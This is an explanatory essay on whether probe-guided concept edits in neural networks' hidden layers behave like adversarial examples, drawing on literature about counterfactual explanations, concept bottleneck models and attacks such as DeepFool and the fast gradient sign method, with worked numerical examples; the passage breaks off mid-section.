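# Counterfactual explanations versus adversarial examples as a test for concept edits in hidden layers

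## What is a concept edit, and why might it be an adversarial perturbation?

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a label by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. A concept edit changes one of the lists in the middle, and is meant to give the network a different value for something a person can name, such as whether the animal in the photograph is fierce. The remaining layers then compute a new label from the changed list. Researchers make these edits to learn whether a network relies on a concept, and sometimes to correct its mistakes.

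Much the same search produces counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. A counterfactual explanation shows a person what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. An adversarial example makes a model fail on an input that looks ordinary. If a concept edit works like an adversarial example, the new label may be little evidence of how the network uses the concept.

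### The parts of an edit

A classifier that names the animal in a photograph x can be split at a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output. If h is the layers before the split and g is the layers after it, the output is g(h(x)). The vector z = h(x) is the activation, with one number for each unit in the layer. It is a natural activation if it comes from a real input and nobody has altered it. The layers in g, called the downstream layers, receive only z, so two photographs with the same z must get the same label.

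The network learned from photographs and species labels, and nobody assigned any unit in z to a concept such as fierceness. To find a concept in the activation, researchers train a probe, q, a small model that predicts the concept from z. Training the probe requires a modest set of examples labeled for whether the concept is present. The probe is often linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the units.

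*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) illustrates the procedure with a photograph of a grizzly bear that a classifier labels "otter". The photograph comes from a dataset of 37,322 images of 50 species, with 85 yes-or-no attributes that include "fierce", "timid" and "muscle". A user checks the concept values that the probe predicts from the activation z and specifies corrected values c′, with a higher value for "fierce". A search then finds an activation z′ close to z from which the probe predicts c′. The downstream layers compute g(z′), and the label changes to "grizzly bear".

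In the fuller version of the example, the user changed several hand-picked concepts at once, so changing "fierce" alone may not have been enough to change the label. The attributes also describe species rather than individual photographs, so every grizzly in the collection counts as fierce, even one that is asleep. A probe could therefore learn "fierce" largely by learning to tell species apart, and an edit along the probe's direction might push the activation more towards "bear" than towards fierceness. Researchers usually discuss these problems in terms of completeness, the degree to which an edit gives the target concept its intended value, and selectivity, the degree to which it leaves other concepts unchanged.

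Laguna and colleagues also use the procedure to change a correct label to a wrong one, from "grizzly" to "polar bear", on another photograph. Because the same method can deliberately produce wrong labels, a correct label after an edit is weak evidence that the edit repaired the network's reasoning. Over a whole data set, the researchers measure the benefit of edits by intervenability, the average fall in prediction loss when someone edits the concept values, usually to the true ones. A high score means that the edits improve the outputs, but it doesn't show how the downstream layers produced them.

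### Concept bottleneck models, where the edit is unambiguous

In a concept bottleneck model, nobody has to search for z′, because one layer has exactly one unit per concept, trained to predict that concept. The output depends on the input only through these predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design for modern deep networks. One of the paper's models reads knee X-rays. It predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to predict a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite that one number, and the model recomputes the grade. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

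The radiologist overwrites the model's value for the concept but does not change the knee. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference by supposing that swelling goes along with arthritis but does not cause it. Giving the model the true value for swelling can still improve its prediction, although inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis. Likewise, a concept edit tests how the network responds, not what would happen if the concept changed in the world.

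A bottleneck makes it clear which number to change, but the edit can still go wrong. In some of the bird classifiers that Koh and colleagues built, the downstream layers take raw scores instead of yes-or-no values, so someone has to choose a score to stand for "yes". They used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training (the 5th for "no") and acknowledged that the choice was ad hoc. In an X-ray model whose training put too little weight on the concepts, supplying the true values made predictions slightly worse. Undesired information can also pass through the bottleneck along with the concepts, according to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), so a unit labelled "bone spur" may carry information about more than bone spurs.

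### Why an ordinary network leaves a choice

An ordinary network has no such unit. Koh and colleagues note that even when a probe predicts a concept well, "it is unclear how to modify the model's activations" to change that concept alone. One reason is that an activation can have many more dimensions than there are concepts. In one of the networks that Laguna and colleagues edited, the activation has 256 numbers and there are 30 concepts. A linear probe for all 30 gives 30 equations in 256 unknowns, so the activation can move in at least 226 dimensions without changing the probe's output. The downstream layers receive all 256 numbers and may respond to any of these changes.

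Edits that produce the same probe reading can have different effects on the output, even in a layer with two units. Let the activations be z = (1, 1), let the probe read the concept as the sum of the two numbers, and let the downstream layers output the first number minus the second. The probe reading is then 2 and the output is 0. Suppose an edit is meant to raise the reading to 4. The activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all give that reading, but the outputs are 2, 0 and −2. Someone who tried only (2, 2), the closest of the three to the starting point, would conclude that the concept has no effect on the output. With (3, 1) they would conclude that it raises the output, and with (1, 3) that it lowers it. The probe reading is not enough to determine which of these activations the network would have computed from a real input with more of the concept in it.

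Rebuilding the network can remove the choice. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) projects a trained network's activation onto a set of concept directions, then trains a new, simple predictor on the projections alone. Each concept again has one number to edit. But the new predictor replaces the original downstream layers, so an edit to the new model is poor evidence about the old one. The new model may also be much less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version reached 68.0% by adding a path from the original activation to the output, but information on that path bypasses the concepts a user could edit.

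What a probe reads can also differ from what the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to read a person's year of birth from the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model. They then took the activation for one person, say someone born in the 1920s, and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. With a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, the average squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. With a probe fitted using a penalty on large weights, the error fell to 7.1, a real but partial effect.

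The cause is in the arithmetic of the fit. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of that direction with birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Least squares sets λ to zero. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can then get an enormous weight on the strength of a minute covariance, whether or not the downstream layers respond to it. Testing the probe on people it had not been fitted to would have raised suspicion in this case, since its error rose sharply. The same test would have failed on a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. There the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the penalised probe's error on new data, and edits along its direction still did almost nothing.

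### Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and plausibility

The two older ideas, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, both concern changes to the input. A counterfactual explanation explains a model's output by giving a nearby input that would have received a different output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank's model refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000. The explanation is that the model would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 and all other facts had stayed the same. The aim is to find the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs. The applicant can understand the explanation without knowing the model's internals.

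An adversarial example is an input close to a real one that the model gets wrong, usually found by optimisation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered varied photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, and AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled them all ostriches. The direction of a change matters much more than its size. When they added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until the digits were barely readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after changes chosen by optimisation, which had roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on naturally occurring data but fail at points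 that are improbable under the data distribution.

Very similar searches produce the loan and ostrich examples, and researchers disagree about what separates the two. One candidate is plausibility, which is how likely the changed input is under the distribution of natural inputs. Wachter and colleagues suggested informally that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a condition. It defines an adversarial example as the nearest input with a different label. A plausible counterfactual must also have a probability of at least ε among real inputs of the new class.

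The condition also matters outside images. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals to a model that predicts law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which obviously don't describe any real student.

The same definition applies to hidden layers. An edited activation is plausible to the degree that natural activations are likely to fall near it, and off-distribution if they never or very rarely do. But nobody can spot a problem by looking at 256 unlabelled numbers, as they could with an impossible race or an income of minus £10,000. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many different editing methods often push activations out of their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not.

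### The worry about the downstream layers

The downstream layers, g, take in a vector and return a label, so they are themselves a classifier. In training, g received activations that h had computed from real inputs, but a concept edit gives it a vector that an optimiser chose. Editing hidden units instead of pixels doesn't protect g from adversarial perturbations, because, as *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) points out, a vector of pixels and a vector of meaningful features are mathematically the same kind of thing. Szegedy and colleagues had already generated adversarial examples from the outputs of hidden layers and used them to train the layers above.

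The search behind a concept edit aims to change the probe's reading, not to produce a wrong label, so any error in g would be a by-product. But only the requirement that z′ stay close to z keeps it near the activations g was trained on, and closeness doesn't rule out an adversarial perturbation, since the altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues were very close to the originals. If the label of the bear photograph changes from "otter" to "grizzly bear", the change is therefore consistent with two explanations. Perhaps g uses fierceness to tell the two animals apart and now has the right value for it. Or z′ may have activated a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an edit.

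## Are counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples the same thing?

The uncertainty about the bear photograph resembles an earlier dispute over what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed plausibility, among other criteria.

### The shared objective

Let f be a trained model, x the original input and y* the output that someone wants instead. Both searches look for the input x′ that minimises

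d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y*).

Here d measures how far x′ is from x, d′ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and λ sets the weight of d′ relative to d. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) gives the objective in this general form. If λ is tiny, the best x′ is almost identical to x, and its output misses the target y*. As λ grows, x′ moves further from x until the output reaches y*. Wachter and colleagues use the squared difference for d′ and raise λ in steps until the output is close enough.

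The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the data instead of the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well for finding counterfactuals. They run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result, because a single run can settle on a solution that is better only than its neighbours. The other results can serve as further explanations of the same decision.

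The objective doesn't depend on whether the change is meant to explain the model or deceive it. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's label, and Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". The objective also omits the correct label for x′, so the search doesn't distinguish a correct new output from an incorrect one.

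### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues nevertheless saw two differences in practice. First, researchers who build attacks usually choose a distance measure that favours small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few so that a person can understand it. Second, a counterfactual should describe a "possible world", a combination of facts that could really occur, and adversarial images do not seem to describe one.

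The distance they suggest adds up the changes to the individual features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of how far each person in the data is from the feature's median. Each change is divided by MADₖ, so changing a feature that varies widely adds less to the distance. The absolute values keep down the number of features that change. Under a squared distance, a single change of 2 adds 4, while two changes of 1 add 2 in total, so the search tends to spread a change across features. With absolute values both options add 2, and the search can put the whole change into whichever feature moves the output most per unit of distance.

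The choice of distance made a large difference in their model of law students, which predicts a first-year grade from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. A predicted grade of 0 is average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a predicted grade of 0.54, and the search looked for the nearest student with a predicted grade of 0. With plain squared distance, and race forced to one of its two real values, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Plain distance counts a point of grade average the same as a point on the exam, even though grade-point averages span only a few points. With the weighted distance, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

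So a poor distance measure can produce an impossible student, and a better one can sometimes fix that. But even the weighted distance returned values for race such as 0.1 and 0.2 until Wachter and colleagues forced race to be 0 or 1. They think describing a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original, but they could enforce this for race only because they knew which values it can take. Nobody has an equally simple rule for which grids of pixels are possible photographs, and Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals for images will be unreliable until someone can better describe which images are realistic.

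A counterfactual can show that a model depends on a feature, but one that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores it. For two Black law students, the nearest counterfactual included a change of race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. For three white students, the nearest counterfactual did not change race, although the same model scored all five students.

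### Whether the changed dimensions mean anything

Browne and Swift deny that either difference separates explanations from attacks. They cite Su and colleagues against the argument from distance, who found that changing one pixel was enough to make a network mislabel most images. Such a change involves as few variables as possible, and a person can see which pixel changed, but that doesn't help anyone understand the decision.

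Freiesleben raises another difficulty for the argument from distance. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any distance measure that matched human judgement would count them as close, and the search would still find them. Freiesleben leaves open how many fewer it would find with a better measure, since only experiments could settle that.

Browne and Swift argue against using possible worlds to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. They point out that researchers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the network still misclassified the photographs. A printed image exists in the world. Edited and manufactured pictures are also common, so it would be odd to call every contrived image impossible.

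The printed images show that adversarial inputs can occur, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that such inputs are very unlikely. Somebody had to design the printed patterns, and Browne and Swift concede that noise with these properties is unlikely to arise by chance. If "possible" means "probable enough among natural inputs", as in the definition that Sevellec and colleagues use, the criterion withstands Browne and Swift's objection. It then separates likely inputs from unlikely ones, but it still has to be shown that this is the same as separating explanations from attacks.

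Their own proposal concerns what the numbers in the vector stand for. In the examples that made counterfactual explanations attractive, the dimensions are things like income, grade-point average and body-mass index, so someone who hears that a higher income would have secured the loan learns something about the decision. It tells a person almost nothing to hear that the network would have labeled an image "car" instead of "building" if a certain pixel had been redder, even if the statement is true. The facts a person would cite, such as the presence of wheels, are spread over many pixels, and a list of changes to separate pixels doesn't recover them, whatever its length.

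By this standard, an explanation does not have to show that the decision was reasonable. If a hiring model would have accepted an applicant of another race, that counterfactual explains the rejection and gives the applicant grounds to contest it. Browne and Swift also treat meaning as a matter of degree, so that a hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that it reliably correlates with whiskers. They suggest that the same search could produce explanations from hidden neurons if researchers knew what those neurons meant.

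Freiesleben replies with counterexamples in both directions. Van Looveren and Klaise generated counterfactuals for images of handwritten digits, and a person can see from one of them that the classifier relies heavily on the lower-left stroke to tell a six from a five. The change as a whole is meaningful even though no individual pixel is. Conversely, Ballet and colleagues built attacks on tabular data with meaningful features, using expert knowledge to find and change features that people consider irrelevant to the decision. Freiesleben also gives the example of a loan applicant who gets the loan by reporting two more pets than she has, which is an attack even though everyone understands what "number of pets" means.

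More recent work has moved further toward meaningful changes to images. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that builds attacks through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The diffusion model is meant to prevent fine-grained, unrealistic changes. The resulting images serve as explanations, apparently without anyone having to name the pixels.

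Browne and Swift's idea can accommodate the digits example if meaning can belong to a pattern of changes rather than to each dimension separately. The pets example is harder to accommodate. The pets counterfactual is an explanation for the same reason the hiring one is, because it reveals that the bank's model responds to something that shouldn't matter. The same altered form therefore both explains the model and leads it to a wrong answer. So whether a change means something to people affects whether it can explain the model, but doesn't determine whether the model's answer is wrong.

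### Error against a truth

For Freiesleben, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. Other researchers had distinguished the two by purpose, with counterfactuals meant to inform and adversarial examples meant to deceive. Freiesleben objects that purposes vary from person to person, while a definition should classify the same input the same way regardless of who wants it. For example, someone can ask for a counterfactual to cheat a bank, and an engineer can generate attacks to understand a model.

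The argument for instead using error to tell the two apart starts with an image classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. Starting from a picture of a 3, the shared search can still find a similar-looking picture that the classifier labels 9 and that really does show a 9. This picture is a counterfactual. But no altered picture can make the classifier give a wrong label, so it has no adversarial examples. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore can't be the same kind of object.

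The argument establishes a difference between the concepts, and it needs only an imaginary classifier to do so. It doesn't tell anyone which of the two a search has returned for a real classifier that makes mistakes. For that, Freiesleben offers definitions:

- x′ is an *alternative* to x if f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- x′ is a *counterfactual* to x if it is an alternative and no other alternative is closer to x.
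- x′ is an *adversarial* to x if it is an alternative within a chosen distance ε of x and f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

The categories overlap. If the closest alternative lies within ε and is misclassified, it is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. If it is classified correctly, it is only a counterfactual, and a misclassified alternative somewhat further away is only an adversarial example. These definitions apply to vectors. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual *explanation* presents a counterfactual in a way a person can understand. Intelligibility, which Browne and Swift treated as the whole difference between the two categories, is therefore a condition on explanations.

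The second criterion in the definitions is closeness. A counterfactual must be as close to x as possible, while an attack only has to be close enough. Suppose a woman has been refused a loan, and the closest alternative gives her a higher salary. A slightly more distant alternative gives her the same higher salary and also makes her a man. If the explanation used the more distant one, her gender would look like part of the cause even though changing it had no effect. An attacker has no reason to avoid such unnecessary changes and may even prefer a more distant point, because attacks that go well past the decision boundary transfer better to other models. Freiesleben considers closeness the less important criterion, since an alternative that isn't quite the closest can still be informative, whereas an input that the model gets right is no use as an attack. The usefulness of the criterion also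 depends on how distance is measured. The law student's closest alternative had a grade-point average of either −1.6 or 3.7, depending on the formula.

The objective doesn't include the true label, so it is puzzling that it so often returns mistakes for images. Freiesleben explains this by the geometry of the data. The space of all pixel grids is enormous, real photographs occupy a tiny part of it, and photographs from different classes lie far apart. A search for the closest grid that the model labels differently will therefore probably stop long before it reaches a real photograph of the other class, at a point unlike anything in the training data. The model has to extrapolate there and does it badly. In tables with few columns, models tend to extrapolate better, the features depend on each other in simpler ways, and researchers often add constraints that keep the search near the data.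 On this account, implausible inputs are likely to produce errors, but implausibility and error aren't the same thing. Freiesleben thinks the dangerous attacks are realistic inputs that the model hasn't seen.

Defining adversarial examples as misclassified inputs requires a true label, which some inputs lack. Experts may disagree about an ambiguous digit, and no correct grade exists for a law student whose race is coded as 0.3. Such inputs can't be adversarial under Freiesleben's definition, so it excludes the strangest results of a search, even though they seem like obvious adversarial examples.

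Browne and Swift make a point in another context that also raises a problem for loans. A picture of a tennis ball shows a tennis ball whatever label a model gives it, but when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the output settles who gets one, and no independent fact makes the decision correct. The true label could be whether the applicant would repay, but nobody finds out if the bank refuses the loan.

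Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown and sketches a substitute test based on causes. The test starts from an input that the model gets right and alters only features with no causal bearing on the true answer. If the output changes, we can tell without a new label that the change is unjustified. The false entry for pets fits this description well. But the test requires at least partial causal knowledge, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are suited to describing pixels.

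### When the methods return the same answer

The arguments so far concern what the two terms should mean. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, instead compared how far apart the results of published counterfactual methods and published attacks are on the same input x. Their theorems cover models that are linear, at least near x. Such a model computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, and gives one label to positive scores and another to negative ones.

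They write the method of Wachter and colleagues, which they call SCFE, as a search for the x′ that minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

where s is the target score. The weight λ now multiplies the distance instead of the miss, so a *small* λ makes the search insist on the target. A linear score changes only when the input moves along w, and any sideways movement adds distance without bringing the score closer to s. The best step is therefore some multiple of w, and setting the derivative to zero gives

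x′ − x = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w.

DeepFool moves to the boundary, where the score is 0, by taking the step −f(x)/‖w‖² · w. This step matches SCFE's when s = 0 and λ approaches 0. Carlini and Wagner's attack also moves along w. Its step is c·w if that doesn't overshoot the boundary, where c is the weight the attack puts on changing the label. This step matches SCFE's when λ approaches 0 and c = (s − f(x))/‖w‖².

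Let w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖² = 25, and let the original score be −5. DeepFool adds (0.6, 0.8) to the input, a step of length 1. Carlini and Wagner's attack adds the same vector if c = 0.2. With s = 0 and λ = 1, SCFE adds about (0.58, 0.77), a step about 0.04 shorter than the other two. With λ = 25, it adds (0.3, 0.4), which moves the input only halfway to the boundary and doesn't change the label.

Since all the steps point the same way, the gap between two methods is just the difference in the lengths of their steps. For SCFE and DeepFool it is

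‖w‖ · | (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) + f(x) / ‖w‖² |.

When s = 0, the gap is proportional to the size of the original score, so the methods agree most closely on inputs near the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper bounds on such gaps. Their bounds are looser than this expression because they also allow for directions perpendicular to w, in which neither method moves the input. The bounds can be large even when the actual gap is almost zero.

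The agreement depends on using the same distance for every method. Pawelczyk and colleagues use Euclidean distance throughout for a fair comparison, which removes the first of the two differences that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. In the numerical case, if the distance is instead the sum of absolute changes with equal weights, the smallest change that raises the score by 5 adds 1.25 to the second feature and leaves the first alone. This step, (0, 1.25), reaches the same boundary as (0.6, 0.8), but it would be a different explanation because the applicant would have to change one feature instead of two.

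The paper also compares C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, with NAE ("natural adversarial example"), an attack by Zhao and colleagues. Both try to keep their results realistic by using a generative model, in which an encoder compresses an input to a short code and a decoder turns codes back into realistic-looking data. Each method searches for a nearby code whose decoded version gets a different label. If the two methods share an encoder and a decoder, and C-CHVAE can change every feature, their objectives are identical. Their results can still differ because each samples codes at random within some radius of the original. Two codes within radii r₁ and r₂ of the same point are at most r₁ + r₂ apart. If the decoder never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, the decoded results are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart.

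To test the bounds, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regressions, which are linear, and small neural networks on three data sets. Adult covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants and concerns release on bail, and German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. All the searches tried to turn an unfavourable output into a favourable one. The results never violated a bound, although for the networks the researchers had to compute the bounds from local linear approximations.

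They also checked whether two methods change the same features by calculating a rank correlation between their changes. It is 1 if the methods rank the changes identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and it ignores the overall size of a change. The averages were:

| Counterfactual method and attack | COMPAS, logistic | COMPAS, network | Adult, logistic | Adult, network | German Credit, logistic | German Credit, network |
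|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE and Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| SCFE and DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| C-CHVAE and NAE | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SCFE and NAE | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE and Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| C-CHVAE and DeepFool | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

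In the top three rows, both methods search the raw features or both search through a generative model, and the correlations run from 0.88 to 1.00. In the bottom three rows, one method searches the raw features and the other searches through a generative model, and the correlations run from 0.44 to 0.86. Whether the search tries to stay realistic affected the results more than whether the method is called an explanation or an attack. This supports using plausibility to distinguish between types of search, but gives little support for using it to separate explanations from attacks, because NAE is an attack that also looks for plausible inputs.

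Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. The similarity they found between the altered inputs can't answer that, because they compared those inputs only with each other and never with a true label. By Freiesleben's definitions, the answer depends on whether the person described by the altered input would repay the loan. If so, the model is right to approve it, and neither DeepFool's output nor SCFE's is an adversarial example. If not, both methods have found an input that the model misclassifies.

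### What can be carried over to hidden layers

We can check whether a concept edit is plausible, whether the dimensions it changes are meaningful, and whether the resulting output is wrong when compared with the true answer. The choice of distance measure affects which edit a search returns, but the one-pixel attacks and the near-identical images make distance a poor test by itself.

Plausibility is the criterion that carries over most directly to hidden layers, where it means how likely the edited activation z′ is under the distribution of natural activations. People can't judge this by eye, so the judgment depends on how well researchers can estimate that distribution from the activations of a large collection of photographs.

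The criterion of meaning is harder to apply to an ordinary hidden layer, because its units have no names. A probe gives one direction a name such as "fierce", and by Browne and Swift's standard the name fits to the extent that the probe's reading reliably tracks fierceness. But an edit may also move the activation in directions that no probe has named.

Error is the hardest criterion to apply to edits in hidden layers. When a search alters a photograph, a person can usually look at the result and judge whether the model's label is wrong. An edited activation may not correspond to any photograph. If an edit changes a grizzly's label to "polar bear", the new label is wrong for the original picture, but it may be right for an animal with the concept values the user asked for.

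## Is a probe-guided edit the same computation as an adversarial attack?

Browne and Swift give an example of a counterfactual explanation that refers to a hidden neuron. A network labels a photograph "building" when hidden neuron 41435, which generally activates for hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have labeled the photograph "car". The explanation works like the one about the loan applicant's income, and it doesn't require an altered photograph.

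Browne and Swift admit that the example is contrived. It assumes that each neuron stands for one thing, but such neurons seem to be the exception. They cite Olah and colleagues, who found a neuron that responds to many kinds of sports ball, another that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no apparent meaning. The example also raises one neuron's activation while holding all the others at their values for a building. A real photograph with clearer hubcaps would probably also raise the activations of the neurons for tyres and windscreens, so the pattern of activations in the explanation might never occur naturally.

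Olah and colleagues also noted that a direction in the layer, which combines many neurons with different weights, can be as meaningful as a single neuron. There are infinitely many directions, so nobody can inspect them all. A probe avoids this problem because researchers choose the concept first and then fit a direction to it.

### The search behind an edit

Once Laguna and colleagues have trained a probe q, they freeze it and search for the edited activation z′ that minimises

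λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where L is the loss the probe was trained with, c′ is the list of concept values the user asks for, and d is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The search starts at z′ = z and follows the gradient until z′ almost stops moving or the steps run out. The downstream layers then compute g(z′).

They modelled this objective on the one that Wachter and colleagues used for counterfactual explanations. If we replace the input x with the activation z, the model f with the probe q and the desired output with c′, the two objectives have the same form. A concept edit is therefore both a counterfactual for the probe and an attack on it. This does not show whether the edit is also an attack on the downstream layers, but that is easy to work out when the probe is linear.

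### The smallest edit for a linear probe

Suppose the probe computes a score q(z) = w·z + b, and the user wants the score to be s. The score has to change by m = s − q(z). Adding a shift δ to the activation changes the score by w·δ, so we need the shortest δ with w·δ = m. As in the comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the shortest shift lies along w:

δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w.

DeepFool takes the same step against a linear classifier when the target score is 0. Here the classifier is the probe.

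Let w = (3, 4) and b = 0, and let the activation be (−1, 0), so the score is −3. To raise the score to 2, we need m = 5. Since ‖w‖² = 25, the shift is (0.6, 0.8) and the edited activation is (−0.4, 0.8). Its score is −1.2 + 3.2 = 2.

Suppose the downstream layers compute 2z₁ − z₂, and a positive output means "car". The edit raises the probe's score by 5 but the output by only 0.4, from −2 to −1.6, so the label doesn't change.

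With several concepts, the smallest edit is a weighted sum of the probes' weight vectors. In the network with 256 units and 30 concepts, this edit can change the activation in at most 30 dimensions and leaves it unchanged in the other 226. Minimizing distance selects one of the many possible edits, but the activation for a real image with different concept values might also differ in the other 226 dimensions.

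The rule also depends on how we measure distance. The table gives the smallest shift that raises the score to 2 under four measures. The last measure assumes that the first and second units are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1 across natural activations.

| Measure of distance | Shift | Probe score | Output (−2 before the edit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | (0.60, 0.80) | 2 | −1.60 |
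| Largest change to any unit | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | −1.29 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (0, 1.25) | 2 | −3.25 |
| Straight-line distance in standard deviations | (1.15, 0.38) | 2 | −0.08 |

All four edits are equally successful by the probe's measure, but one leaves the output almost at zero and another moves it in the wrong direction. A finding that "the output rose when we added the concept" therefore depends partly on the choice of distance.

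### Attack algorithms aimed at a probe

The second row of the table corresponds to a well-known attack. Suppose no unit may change by more than ε. To raise w·δ as far as possible, every unit should move by the full ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. The shift is

δ = ε · sign(w),

and the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a nonlinear probe, the gradient of the score takes the place of w. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for attacking image classifiers. The changes to single units can be tiny and still add up. In a layer with 768 units, a limit of 0.1 per unit allows a shift with a straight-line length of about 2.8.

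Wachter and colleagues noted that many optimisers from the adversarial attack literature would also work for finding counterfactuals. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, use such optimisers on hidden layers and call the results gradient-based interventions. They took the idea from Kos, Fischer and Song, who worked with an image generator that encodes and decodes pictures. Kos and colleagues trained a classifier on the codes and attacked it, and the decoded picture resembled the class they had targeted. Davies and colleagues treat the early layers of a language model as the encoder and the remaining layers as the decoder.

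Davies and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models that fill in missing words. One test sentence is "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", and the right answer is "device". It tests the relation "is a kind of", one of 14 in the data, which also include "part of" and "used for". For each relation, they trained a probe with two hidden layers to recognise it from final-layer activations. They then attacked the probe by altering the activation until the probe classified the relation as absent, and had the model fill in the blank from the altered activation. They used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which takes many small sign steps and pulls the activation back within the limit ε after each one. They kept ε at 0.1 because at 0.3 even random changes did considerable damage.

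The method's main advantage is that it works with any probe that has a gradient, so it doesn't assume that the model stores the concept along a straight line. But the results are hard to interpret. Davies and colleagues score a model from 0 to 1. A perfect model changes its predictions completely when the attack removes the relation the sentence is about, and keeps them when the attack removes any of the other 13. BERT averaged 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. Davies and colleagues compare these scores with 0.07, the score of a model whose predictions change completely after every attack, but a model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14, or about 0.93. Scores below 0.4 imply that attacks on the 13 irrelevant relations replaced more than half of the predictions. Davies and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on irrelevant relations. The attacks may also have disturbed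 more than the relation they targeted, a side effect that Canby and colleagues later measured.

### The output is missing from the objective

The main difference from an ordinary attack on a network is that g does not appear in the objective of a concept edit.

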